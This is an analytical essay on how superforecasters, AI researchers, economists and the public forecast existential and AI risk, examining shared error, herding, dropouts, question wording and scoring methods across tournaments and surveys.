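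Participants could win prizes for accuracy on questions that resolved in 2024 and 2030. On some questions they also predicted other participants' forecasts, and the organisers paid bonuses to people who did this well and wrote persuasive explanations. Most people spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

### Where the groups ended up

These are some of the median forecasts at the end:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
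|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years | 9% | 20% |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| A pathogen that nobody engineered kills more than 1% of people within five years | 3.62% | 8.14% |
| Humanity goes extinct | 1% | 6% |
| Humanity goes extinct because of nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The experts' figures are a little over twice the superforecasters' for the first three events, but six and seven times as high for extinction. In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Clancy used the forecasts to estimate the yearly extinction risk from new biotechnology, and his estimate based on the experts' forecasts was 140 times higher than the one based on the superforecasters'. In his model, whether faster scientific progress is desirable can depend on which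 estimate is used.

Participants who gave high estimates for one threat tended to give high estimates for the others. Some beliefs, such as that governments handle emergencies badly, are relevant to several threats. But the pattern also suggests that each person relied on a general sense of how dangerous the world is when answering every question. If so, their estimates for the three main threats are not independent tests of their judgment.

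The tournament's forecasts may also all be too high or all be too low. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind the tournament, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". In a survey of the public, answers were six orders of magnitude lower when people gave odds instead of percentages.

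### Movement within teams and between groups

In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues report that neither group materially changed the other's views. This is good evidence against herding between the two groups. It is much weaker evidence about herding within each group, because members can converge on their group's median without changing it.

Suppose ten superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 2, 4, 8 and 15%. Their median is 1%. If each of them moves halfway towards it, the estimates run from 0.55% to 8%, but the median is still 1%. Comparing only the medians would miss this convergence. To measure convergence within teams, a researcher would compare the spread of each team's forecasts at stages 1 and 2, then check whether the forecasters had learned anything that justified the change.

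Dropouts can also distort the medians. Readers of the tournament report noted that 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. Suppose ten experts begin at 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15, 20 and 30%, with a median of 6%, and the five with the lowest estimates leave. The superforecasters then persuade the remaining experts to cut their estimates by 60%, to 2.8, 4, 6, 8 and 12%. The median is still 6%, even though every remaining expert lowered their estimate. Comparing the same people's first and last forecasts would avoid this problem.

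Nobody knows which experts were more likely to drop out. One reader suggested that experts who commit months to an unusual project are open to unusual beliefs, which would mean the more worried experts stayed. A participant thought that dropouts had contributed to the lack of convergence but that other reasons mattered more.

### Why neither side moved

Karger and colleagues say the result would be puzzling if participants were methodically updating by Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely the further off any embarrassment would be. They point out that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

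Both findings fit the explanation, but they could also have other causes. Someone with a consistent theory that AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses humans would also give ordinary short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones. People also often overestimate how many others share their view, even when that view is correct.

People who share evidence and follow Bayes' rule can still end up further apart. Suppose a superforecaster at 1% and an expert at 6% both learn of evidence that is five times likelier if extinction is coming. The superforecaster should move to 4.8% and the expert to 24%, which widens the gap between them from 5 percentage points to 19. But Bayes' rule does require people to move when they learn something new and important, so the puzzle is that the medians hardly moved. This suggests that people heard little they considered new, or did not believe it.

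Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gave more ordinary reasons. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. They found most teammates' notes hard to read and thought they seemed hastily written. They would have preferred teams of three to five people to a dozen "mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant had never seen comment threads change minds the way a good conversation can, and kept wanting to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides more stubborn.

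Usernames, like anonymity in a Delphi study, should reduce the pressure to protect a reputation. But because of them, people may also feel no need to answer a stranger's argument, and so neither defer to it nor learn from it.

Some experts had evidence they could not share. A biology expert who took part wrote in a public comment that the tournament's rules on hazardous information partly explained the failure to persuade the superforecasters that the biological risks were higher. In that case, the superforecasters may have been reasonable not to raise their estimates, because they could see that an expert was worried but could not examine the reasons, and they had no record of that expert's accuracy on comparable questions.

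### Scoring people on one another's forecasts

Prizes for accuracy give people little incentive on a question that resolves in 2100, so the tournament's organisers also paid participants for predicting each other's forecasts. This method is related to reciprocal scoring, in which two teams predict each other's median. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the case for that approach. If the other team consists of careful forecasters, the best way to predict their answer is to work out the right answer.

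The obvious danger of rewarding forecasters for matching each other is that they all settle on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Someone who makes no effort says zero, a quick search gives 100 million and serious modelling gives 500 million. If the three win a prize only when their answers match, they do as well by all saying zero as by all doing the modelling. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the modelling, the other two have to do it as well to match.

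This solution assumes that everyone who works hard expects others who do the same to reach the same answer. The tournament is evidence against that assumption, because its participants put in dozens of hours and the two groups still finished at 1% and 6%. On a question like this, a forecaster who wants the prize has to predict the other team's opinions as well as the facts.

#### Private evidence

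A forecaster also has little reason to use evidence that the other team lacks. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of two people who win money if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. In theory, such games can at best elicit common knowledge.

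Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share information freely. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the team will miss it only about 0.5% of the time. However, the chances are rarely independent. If the fact is in an article in a language that nobody on the team reads, 50 people are no more likely to find it than one.

Karger and colleagues' mathematical model leaves out this problem because its forecasters have only private evidence. Each forecaster wants to be close to the truth, with weight α, and close to the others' average, with weight π, the prize. Without shared evidence, a forecaster's best guess about the others' average is the same as their best guess about the truth, so the two goals don't conflict.

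Adding a public report turns this into Morris and Shin's model of people who want to agree, with a herding level of h = π / (α + π). If the ten dam engineers care three times as much about the prize as about the truth (π = 3α), h is 0.75. Each engineer then gives the published report a weight of 0.8 and their own simulation 0.2, although equal weights would be most accurate for each of them. The error variance of their average rises from 0.275 to 0.644. A bigger prize raises it further, though it may also make them work harder on their simulations.

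#### The experiment

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They were randomly assigned to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a draw for prizes unrelated to accuracy. Separately, 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

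The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations, compared with the average error of the people in the prize draw. More negative numbers mean smaller errors.

| Prize | People | Error of the middle estimate | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| For accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| For predicting the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
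| For accuracy (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, predicting the superforecasters' forecasts worked as well as predicting the outcome. It worked slightly worse when people had to give a range of possible values, a statistically significant difference. The two groups spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources.

Lehmann argues that this tests something easier than reciprocal scoring. The superforecasters were competing for accuracy, and participants may have expected them to be close to the truth, so estimating the truth was a sensible way to predict them. Two equally skilled teams predicting each other have no such fixed target. Lehmann also suspects that skilled forecasters might be better at colluding, and that experts might hold back private information.

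Evidence on scoring people against one another's reports is mixed. Lehmann describes a 2025 experiment by Atanasov and others in which scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts made estimates of low-probability events more accurate than paying nothing for accuracy, and about as accurate as Brier scoring. But when Gao and others paid people for matching one another's reports in a simple repeated game, the players soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better. People paid a fixed amount were more truthful. The game made collusion unusually easy and honesty took no effort, so it probably overstates the danger for forecasting.

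In another study, Karger and colleagues had two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predict each other's estimates of how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams' medians were fairly similar, which suggests the method is consistent, but we cannot observe how many people would have died under a policy that nobody adopted. The medians could also have been similar because both teams had read the same epidemiology.

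#### Good predictors of others and their own estimates

In the tournament, participants who were good at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. This does not necessarily mean that they were also better at judging the risks.

But the same pattern would appear if everyone assumed that others thought as they did. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 30%, and each predicts that the superforecasters' median will match their own estimate. That median was 1%, so the first expert would be exactly right and the second would be off by 29 percentage points, though neither would have shown any insight into other people. The people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, which suggests that some participants did project their own views.

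### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. According to FRI's summary, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance.

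Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to results that later occurred. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
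| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did much better here, but how much better depends on how closely the four results were related. If they were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. That would be strong evidence for the experts, at roughly 65 to 1. But the same improvements in language models probably contributed to all four. If the least likely result could happen only when the other three did too, the chance of all four would be 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and the evidence for the experts would be less than 4 to 1.

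The experts' advantage reversed on climate technology, where both groups expected too much:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In all these cases, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Specialists may be too hopeful about their own field, or they may know about advances that outsiders miss. Six results are too few to show which is more common.

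### Wrong in the same direction

The two groups argued for months without converging, but their errors suggest that they were not independent sources of judgment. Both groups erred in the same direction on all six results, so combining their forecasts would have helped very little. For hydrogen, the average of the two medians is $4.00, and its squared error is only 2% below the average squared error of the separate medians. The reduction is 9% for carbon capture and 0.1% for the Mathematical Olympiad.

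Disagreement between forecasts helps their average when the truth lies between them, and the size of the disagreement does not determine how useful it is. The hydrogen medians were a dollar apart. If they had been $7 and $8, the gap would have been the same, but their average would have matched the actual figure of $7.50.

Herding between the groups is an unlikely cause of the shared error, since few people changed their minds. Shared information is a more plausible cause. Everybody forecast before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, with the same published test scores and the same recent history of progress. If most people relied on that history, faster progress would have surprised them all. Some of the shared error may also be due to chance.

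The range from 1% to 6% for human extinction therefore shows how far the two groups disagree, and should not be treated as a margin of error. The truth can lie outside the range, as it did for hydrogen and carbon capture. The short-run errors do not show whether it would lie above or below. Both groups underestimated AI progress, which could mean that they also underestimate the danger from AI, but only if faster progress makes disaster more likely. They also overestimated progress in other areas.

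The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, a gain that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 84th percentile. So even after months of contact, participants still made many errors that they did not share, and these cancelled out in the median. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

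FRI also looked for a link between short-run accuracy and long-run views, which would have shown whose estimates of extinction to trust, but found correlations close to zero. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to stand out from chance. Accuracy on 38 questions is also only a rough measure of a person's skill, which makes any real link look weaker. The result rules out a strong link but not a modest one in either direction.

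The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

### Dependence within teams

FRI's accuracy results compare experts, superforecasters, the public and simple rules. These comparisons cannot show whether teammates shared more errors than people on different teams, which is the most important question for herding. Participants' accounts suggest that deference did occur. The biology expert who could not share hazardous information also admitted to going along with everyone else's predictions on AI because they had nothing to contribute. That is a sensible choice for one person, but it adds a forecast without adding evidence.

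Such dependence could make a large crowd equivalent to only a few independent forecasters. As an invented example, suppose that the errors of 80 superforecasters and 80 experts correlate at 0.6 within each group and 0.2 between the groups. The 160 people would then be equivalent to about 2.5 independent forecasters, or about 1.8 if the correlation between the groups were 0.5.

Dependence between teammates' forecasts also affects the reported uncertainty. One reader of the tournament report noticed that the confidence intervals for the median extinction forecasts were narrow, with upper limits only two to five times the lower ones. These intervals reflect uncertainty about a group's median forecast and leave out each person's own uncertainty about the future. They are also too narrow if the calculation assumed that teammates' forecasts were independent. With teams of ten and a correlation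 of 0.3, a proper interval would be almost twice as wide.

The Unjournal (2024), which publishes evaluations of research, released two evaluations of the tournament report. It later commented, based on a comparison by an AI model, that the journal version had adopted some suggestions but not several larger ones, including requests for more statistical metrics and inference.

Researchers could still use existing records to address part of the problem. They could test whether teammates' errors on the 38 resolved questions were more alike than the errors of comparable people on different teams, as Beaumaster and Schrater did for geopolitical forecasts. They could also check whether the median of everyone's private first forecasts was more accurate than the median of their last ones.

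### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

If the groups failed to converge because their discussion was poor, better discussion should bring them closer. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, calls the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, found through staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism community.

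Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, discussed it online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. The question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

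| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| At the end | 0.12% | 20% |

The gap between the two groups narrowed by a fifth in percentage points but by only about 8% in log-odds, which suit small probabilities better. The concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. Some of the movement was unrelated to the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

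Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for their disagreement. This project covered one subject and gave people more direct contact than the 2022 tournament did, but it still produced little agreement, which weakens the complaints about the tournament's format. It does not rule them out, because the concerned group spent less than half as much time on the project as the sceptics did.

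#### Questions that would change people's minds

One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would report by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, FRI expected the answer to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

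A small expected effect is not surprising, because people who expected a future answer to lower their estimate on average should have lowered it already. Suppose a concerned participant's estimate is 25%, and they give a 20% chance to some reassuring event. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, which still averages 25% when weighted by the chance of each outcome. Two people who disagree can expect their estimates to move closer only because each thinks the other is wrong about what will happen.

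Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics put the chance that AI would outperform humans on most economically relevant tasks by 2100 at 90%, and the concerned put it at 88%. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

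The groups also began from different reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinctions that often followed when a more intelligent species, such as humans, arrived among less intelligent ones. Neither shared news about AI nor a record of accuracy on short-range questions shows which comparison is right. If slow change is the wrong comparison, the sceptics who relied on it all share the same error, even without herding. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

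Both groups also showed a sign of deference. For each, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. FRI thinks people mostly meant that a change of mind among people they trust would signal important new evidence, though some may simply want to agree with their friends. If everyone has either motive, members who privately have doubts may wait for others to speak up first, and their colleagues will read the silence as a sign that no one has changed their mind. Once a few do speak up, they may start a cascade.

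## Surveys of AI experts

People usually answer surveys alone, unlike participants in the 2022 tournament, who argued with one another for months. Any agreement among survey respondents must therefore come from what they already shared, from who chose to take part, or from the wording of the questions. AI researchers are a good group for studying these causes because survey teams have asked them the same questions several times and randomly varied the wording.

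### AI researchers from 2016 to 2023

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Its main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked when all labour would be automatable, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability against time. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The dates below, mostly from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, are the years in which the average curve reaches 50%. The numbers of answers come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025).

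| Survey | Answers on HLMI | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2061 | 2136 | 5% |
| 2019 (separate survey) | 524 took part | 2060 | Not comparable | 2% |
| 2022 | 461 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

The 2019 survey asked when machines would be able to do almost all tasks humans can do, so its forecast date is only roughly comparable with the others.

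Individual answers varied widely. In 2023, respondents' probabilities of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. About four in ten respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes less than a 5% chance, while one in ten gave them at least 25%. Answers copied from one another would not vary this much, but widely varying answers can still share an error if they are centered on the wrong value. Respondents also seemed to underestimate how much they disagreed. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 44% thought they did not disagree much with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, and only 10% thought they disagreed a lot.

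The averages were unstable too. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier and the date for full automation moved 28 years later. Between 2022 and 2023, they moved 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively.

These forecasts are now dated, and nobody seems to have published a newer round. Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in *FAQ* in October 2025 that a 2024 round had taken place and that its results were coming soon. In May 2026 the AI Impacts blog still listed no results, and a review from that spring, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), relied on the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

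### Who answers

Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took the survey, and the other 85% could hold quite different views. Critics suspect that people worried about AI were more likely to take part, which would make the 5% median a result of selection bias. Grace gives several reasons to doubt this. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

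The median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought about those effects only a little or very little. This is the best evidence that concerned researchers did not produce the figure by responding in large numbers.

The same finding makes the figure harder to interpret. People who have barely considered a question can't have much evidence about it, so 5% may be what many people write when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". This would also explain why the median stayed at 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the expected date of HLMI moved by 13 years. Thousands of strangers can agree because they use numbers in the same way, not only because they share evidence.

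There was some selection in who responded. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond. They expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than the others and gave higher estimates of the risk, so their underrepresentation would have made HLMI seem further away and less risky in the results.

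### Wording as an error that everyone shares

Respondents put full automation of labour 75 years later than HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. The two should arrive at about the same time, since an occupation consists of tasks and HLMI can do every task. The team randomly assigned each respondent one of the two questions, so the gap must come from the questions themselves.

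*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* does not establish which difference between the HLMI and automation questions affected the forecasts. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The automation question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Picturing the hardest case first probably leads people to give a later date. The most common answers to that request were jobs in computing and mathematics, which may reflect expertise or a tendency for people to think their own work is unusually hard to replace.

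The question format also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the probability of HLMI within fixed numbers of years, and the other half gave the number of years until fixed probabilities. In 2023 the first format produced a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, and the second, within 17 years. This gap is larger than the shift in the forecast between 2022 and 2023.

In a third example, the estimates broke a rule of probability. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, and another estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would do so. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so the second probability should not be higher. But the median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for the broader event, and the means were 19.4% and 16.2%. The difference between the means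 is about 2.7 standard errors, and the 2022 survey produced the same pattern. The second group apparently gave higher estimates because naming a specific danger made it easier to imagine.

The largest known effect comes from a survey of the public that FRI reported in 2023. College graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events, their median was about 750,000 times lower, or roughly 1 in 15 million, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). Because the format and the examples changed together, the comparison does not show which mattered more. The examples may have anchored people on tiny numbers, or the percentage scale may have kept them from giving a number as small as they believed.

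Nobody appears to have tried the "1 in X" format on AI researchers. They are used to numbers and might be less sensitive to the format. Those who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher probabilities, so perhaps their estimates would not drop to 1 in 15 million.

Averaging more responses narrows the confidence interval but cannot remove an effect like this, because everyone who answers a question reads the same words. Suppose the right answer lies midway between the two formats' medians on a logarithmic scale, so each format is off by a factor of about 870. Suppose also that people who see the same format typically differ from its median by a factor of 10. If the survey's organiser picks one of the formats at random, the errors of any two respondents then correlate at 0.9. Even a very large sample is equivalent to only about 1.1 independent forecasters.

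AI Impacts asks half its sample for dates in each format, which reveals the effect of the format. Combining the two removes the error only if they err by similar amounts in opposite directions, which nobody can check for an event that hasn't happened. Comparisons over time are safer, because most of the effect should cancel if the wording stays the same. In 2023, even respondents given the format that produced later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. The format therefore doesn't explain the shift between those surveys, though it may have distorted the dates themselves.

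### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Another weakness of the researcher surveys is that they mostly reached different people each time. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids this by returning to the same people. FRI launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. Its experts are computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, and FRI asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Panellists also wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts. They answer alone, but FRI publishes the results of each survey, so they can read the panel's medians before the next one.

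In April and May 2026, FRI asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a highly skilled professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the median expert put the date at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047.

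The 2050 date excludes the 20% chance that panellists do not reach agreement this century. Roughly combining the medians, experts gave about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an even chance only in the late 2050s. This is later than the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023, even though HLMI includes physical work and AI advanced a great deal in the two and a half years between the surveys. The choice of panel and question apparently affected the date more than that progress did.

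On short-range questions, the panel has tended to expect too little:

- In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes. The set had only 15 problems, so the model's score rests on five correct answers.
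- In spring 2026, experts forecast the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

On the second question, the median answer was 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public, so all the groups' medians were similar. Progress on benchmarks had also surprised both groups in the 2022 tournament.

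#### Predicting the panel's own opinion

One LEAP question drew criticism because it asked panellists to forecast one another's judgments. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each description as the best match at the end of that year. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which FRI at first presented as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objected that the share of panellists expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability that it will happen.

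The objection is correct, because an answer of 23% is compatible with any probability from zero to about 46% that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. A panellist who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose it should answer 23%, though they see no chance of a majority. A panellist who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will should also answer 23%. One who sees a 46% chance that just over half will choose it, and otherwise expects nobody to, should give nearly the same answer. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), FRI then changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

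The question also makes herding harder to detect because, as with AGI, the panel forecasts a verdict that it will itself deliver. A panellist who is convinced that rapid progress is coming should still give it a low probability if they expect colleagues to be slow to recognise it. FRI needs someone to judge "rapid progress" because it has no official measure, but judges from outside the panel would avoid the circularity.

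### A Millennium Prize problem

LEAP's forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems offer a rare chance to check a panel's predictions of an unprecedented event. In 2025 the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one of the problems, or substantially helping to, by 2027, and the other two groups gave similar forecasts. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours.

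The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were further off. They gave AI an even chance of being able to solve such a problem by about 2050.

The result was five times as likely under a forecast of 50% as under the panel's forecast, which is useful but limited evidence against the panel. It adds little to the evidence from the panel's other underestimates, because unexpectedly fast AI progress could explain all of them. The case does show that agreement among three groups with very different backgrounds did not protect them from being wrong together.

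The panellists' written reasons suggest why they agreed. Those who gave low forecasts relied on the record of past solutions. Those who gave high forecasts often cited a public statement from January 2025, in which the head of Google DeepMind said that the company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems, which later turned out to be Navier–Stokes. Since the statement was available to everyone on the panel, the two groups differed mainly in how much weight they gave to a company's account of its own work. The sceptics had a fair point, and a different company eventually published the solution. But the record of past solutions contained no information about AI, so everyone who relied on it overlooked the same factor.

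### Where economists disagree

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, separates disagreement about AI itself from disagreement about its consequences, a distinction that averages hide. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public forecast the US economy. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast outcomes such as economic growth, both overall and assuming each scenario had happened. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 2.5% of the experts contacted ended up in the final sample, so selection could matter more here than in the researcher surveys.

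Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' probability distributions and divided the total variance into four parts:

| Part of the variance | Economic growth, 2030 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
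| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Economists disagreed far more about what a given level of AI would do to the economy than about which level to expect. This contradicts Tom Cunningham, an economist who argued in 2025 that the real dispute was over how fast AI would improve.

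The result depends on what these economists believe about growth. Their median forecasts for growth in 2030 were 2.0% in the slow scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Moving that 13-point difference in probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one would raise expected growth by only 0.17 points, so disagreement about the pace of AI can hardly affect their forecasts. For someone who expects rapid AI to produce growth of 30% a year, the same shift would raise expected growth by almost 4 points. The decomposition therefore applies to this group of economists and cannot settle the wider debate.

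Karger and colleagues also point out that two people who both imagine "rapid progress" may picture different machines, and the method would count that difference as disagreement about economics. They think the effect is small because the written reasons describe similar machines.

The table can also be used to estimate shared error, though Karger and colleagues did not design it for that purpose. For growth in 2030, disagreement makes up about 16% of the variance and the economists' own uncertainty about 84%. If they judged that uncertainty correctly, a typical forecast will miss by about 1.4 points, while the forecasts differ from one another by only about 0.6. If the errors were independent, the forecasts would differ from one another by as much as they miss. A correlation of about 0.8 between errors would explain the difference, and would make the whole group equivalent to about 1.2 independent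 forecasters. Most of this shared error is probably unavoidable, since nobody can foresee a recession or a war several years away.

A smaller part may come from the survey itself, which showed respondents charts of past data next to each question. Growth had averaged 2.4% over the five years to 2025, and economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public all gave median forecasts of 2.4% or 2.5% for the next five. Karger and colleagues suggest that people may have anchored too strongly on the charts. They could test this by hiding the charts from a random half of the respondents.

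### Forecasts for 2025, scored

Few AI surveys ask enough short-range questions to allow scoring. One exception is the AI Digest's survey, which collected 421 people's forecasts for 2025. The AI Digest is a website that explains AI, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published the results. The organisers recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter, so the respondents were self-selected, and their views were distinctive. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

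| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
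| Americans naming computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

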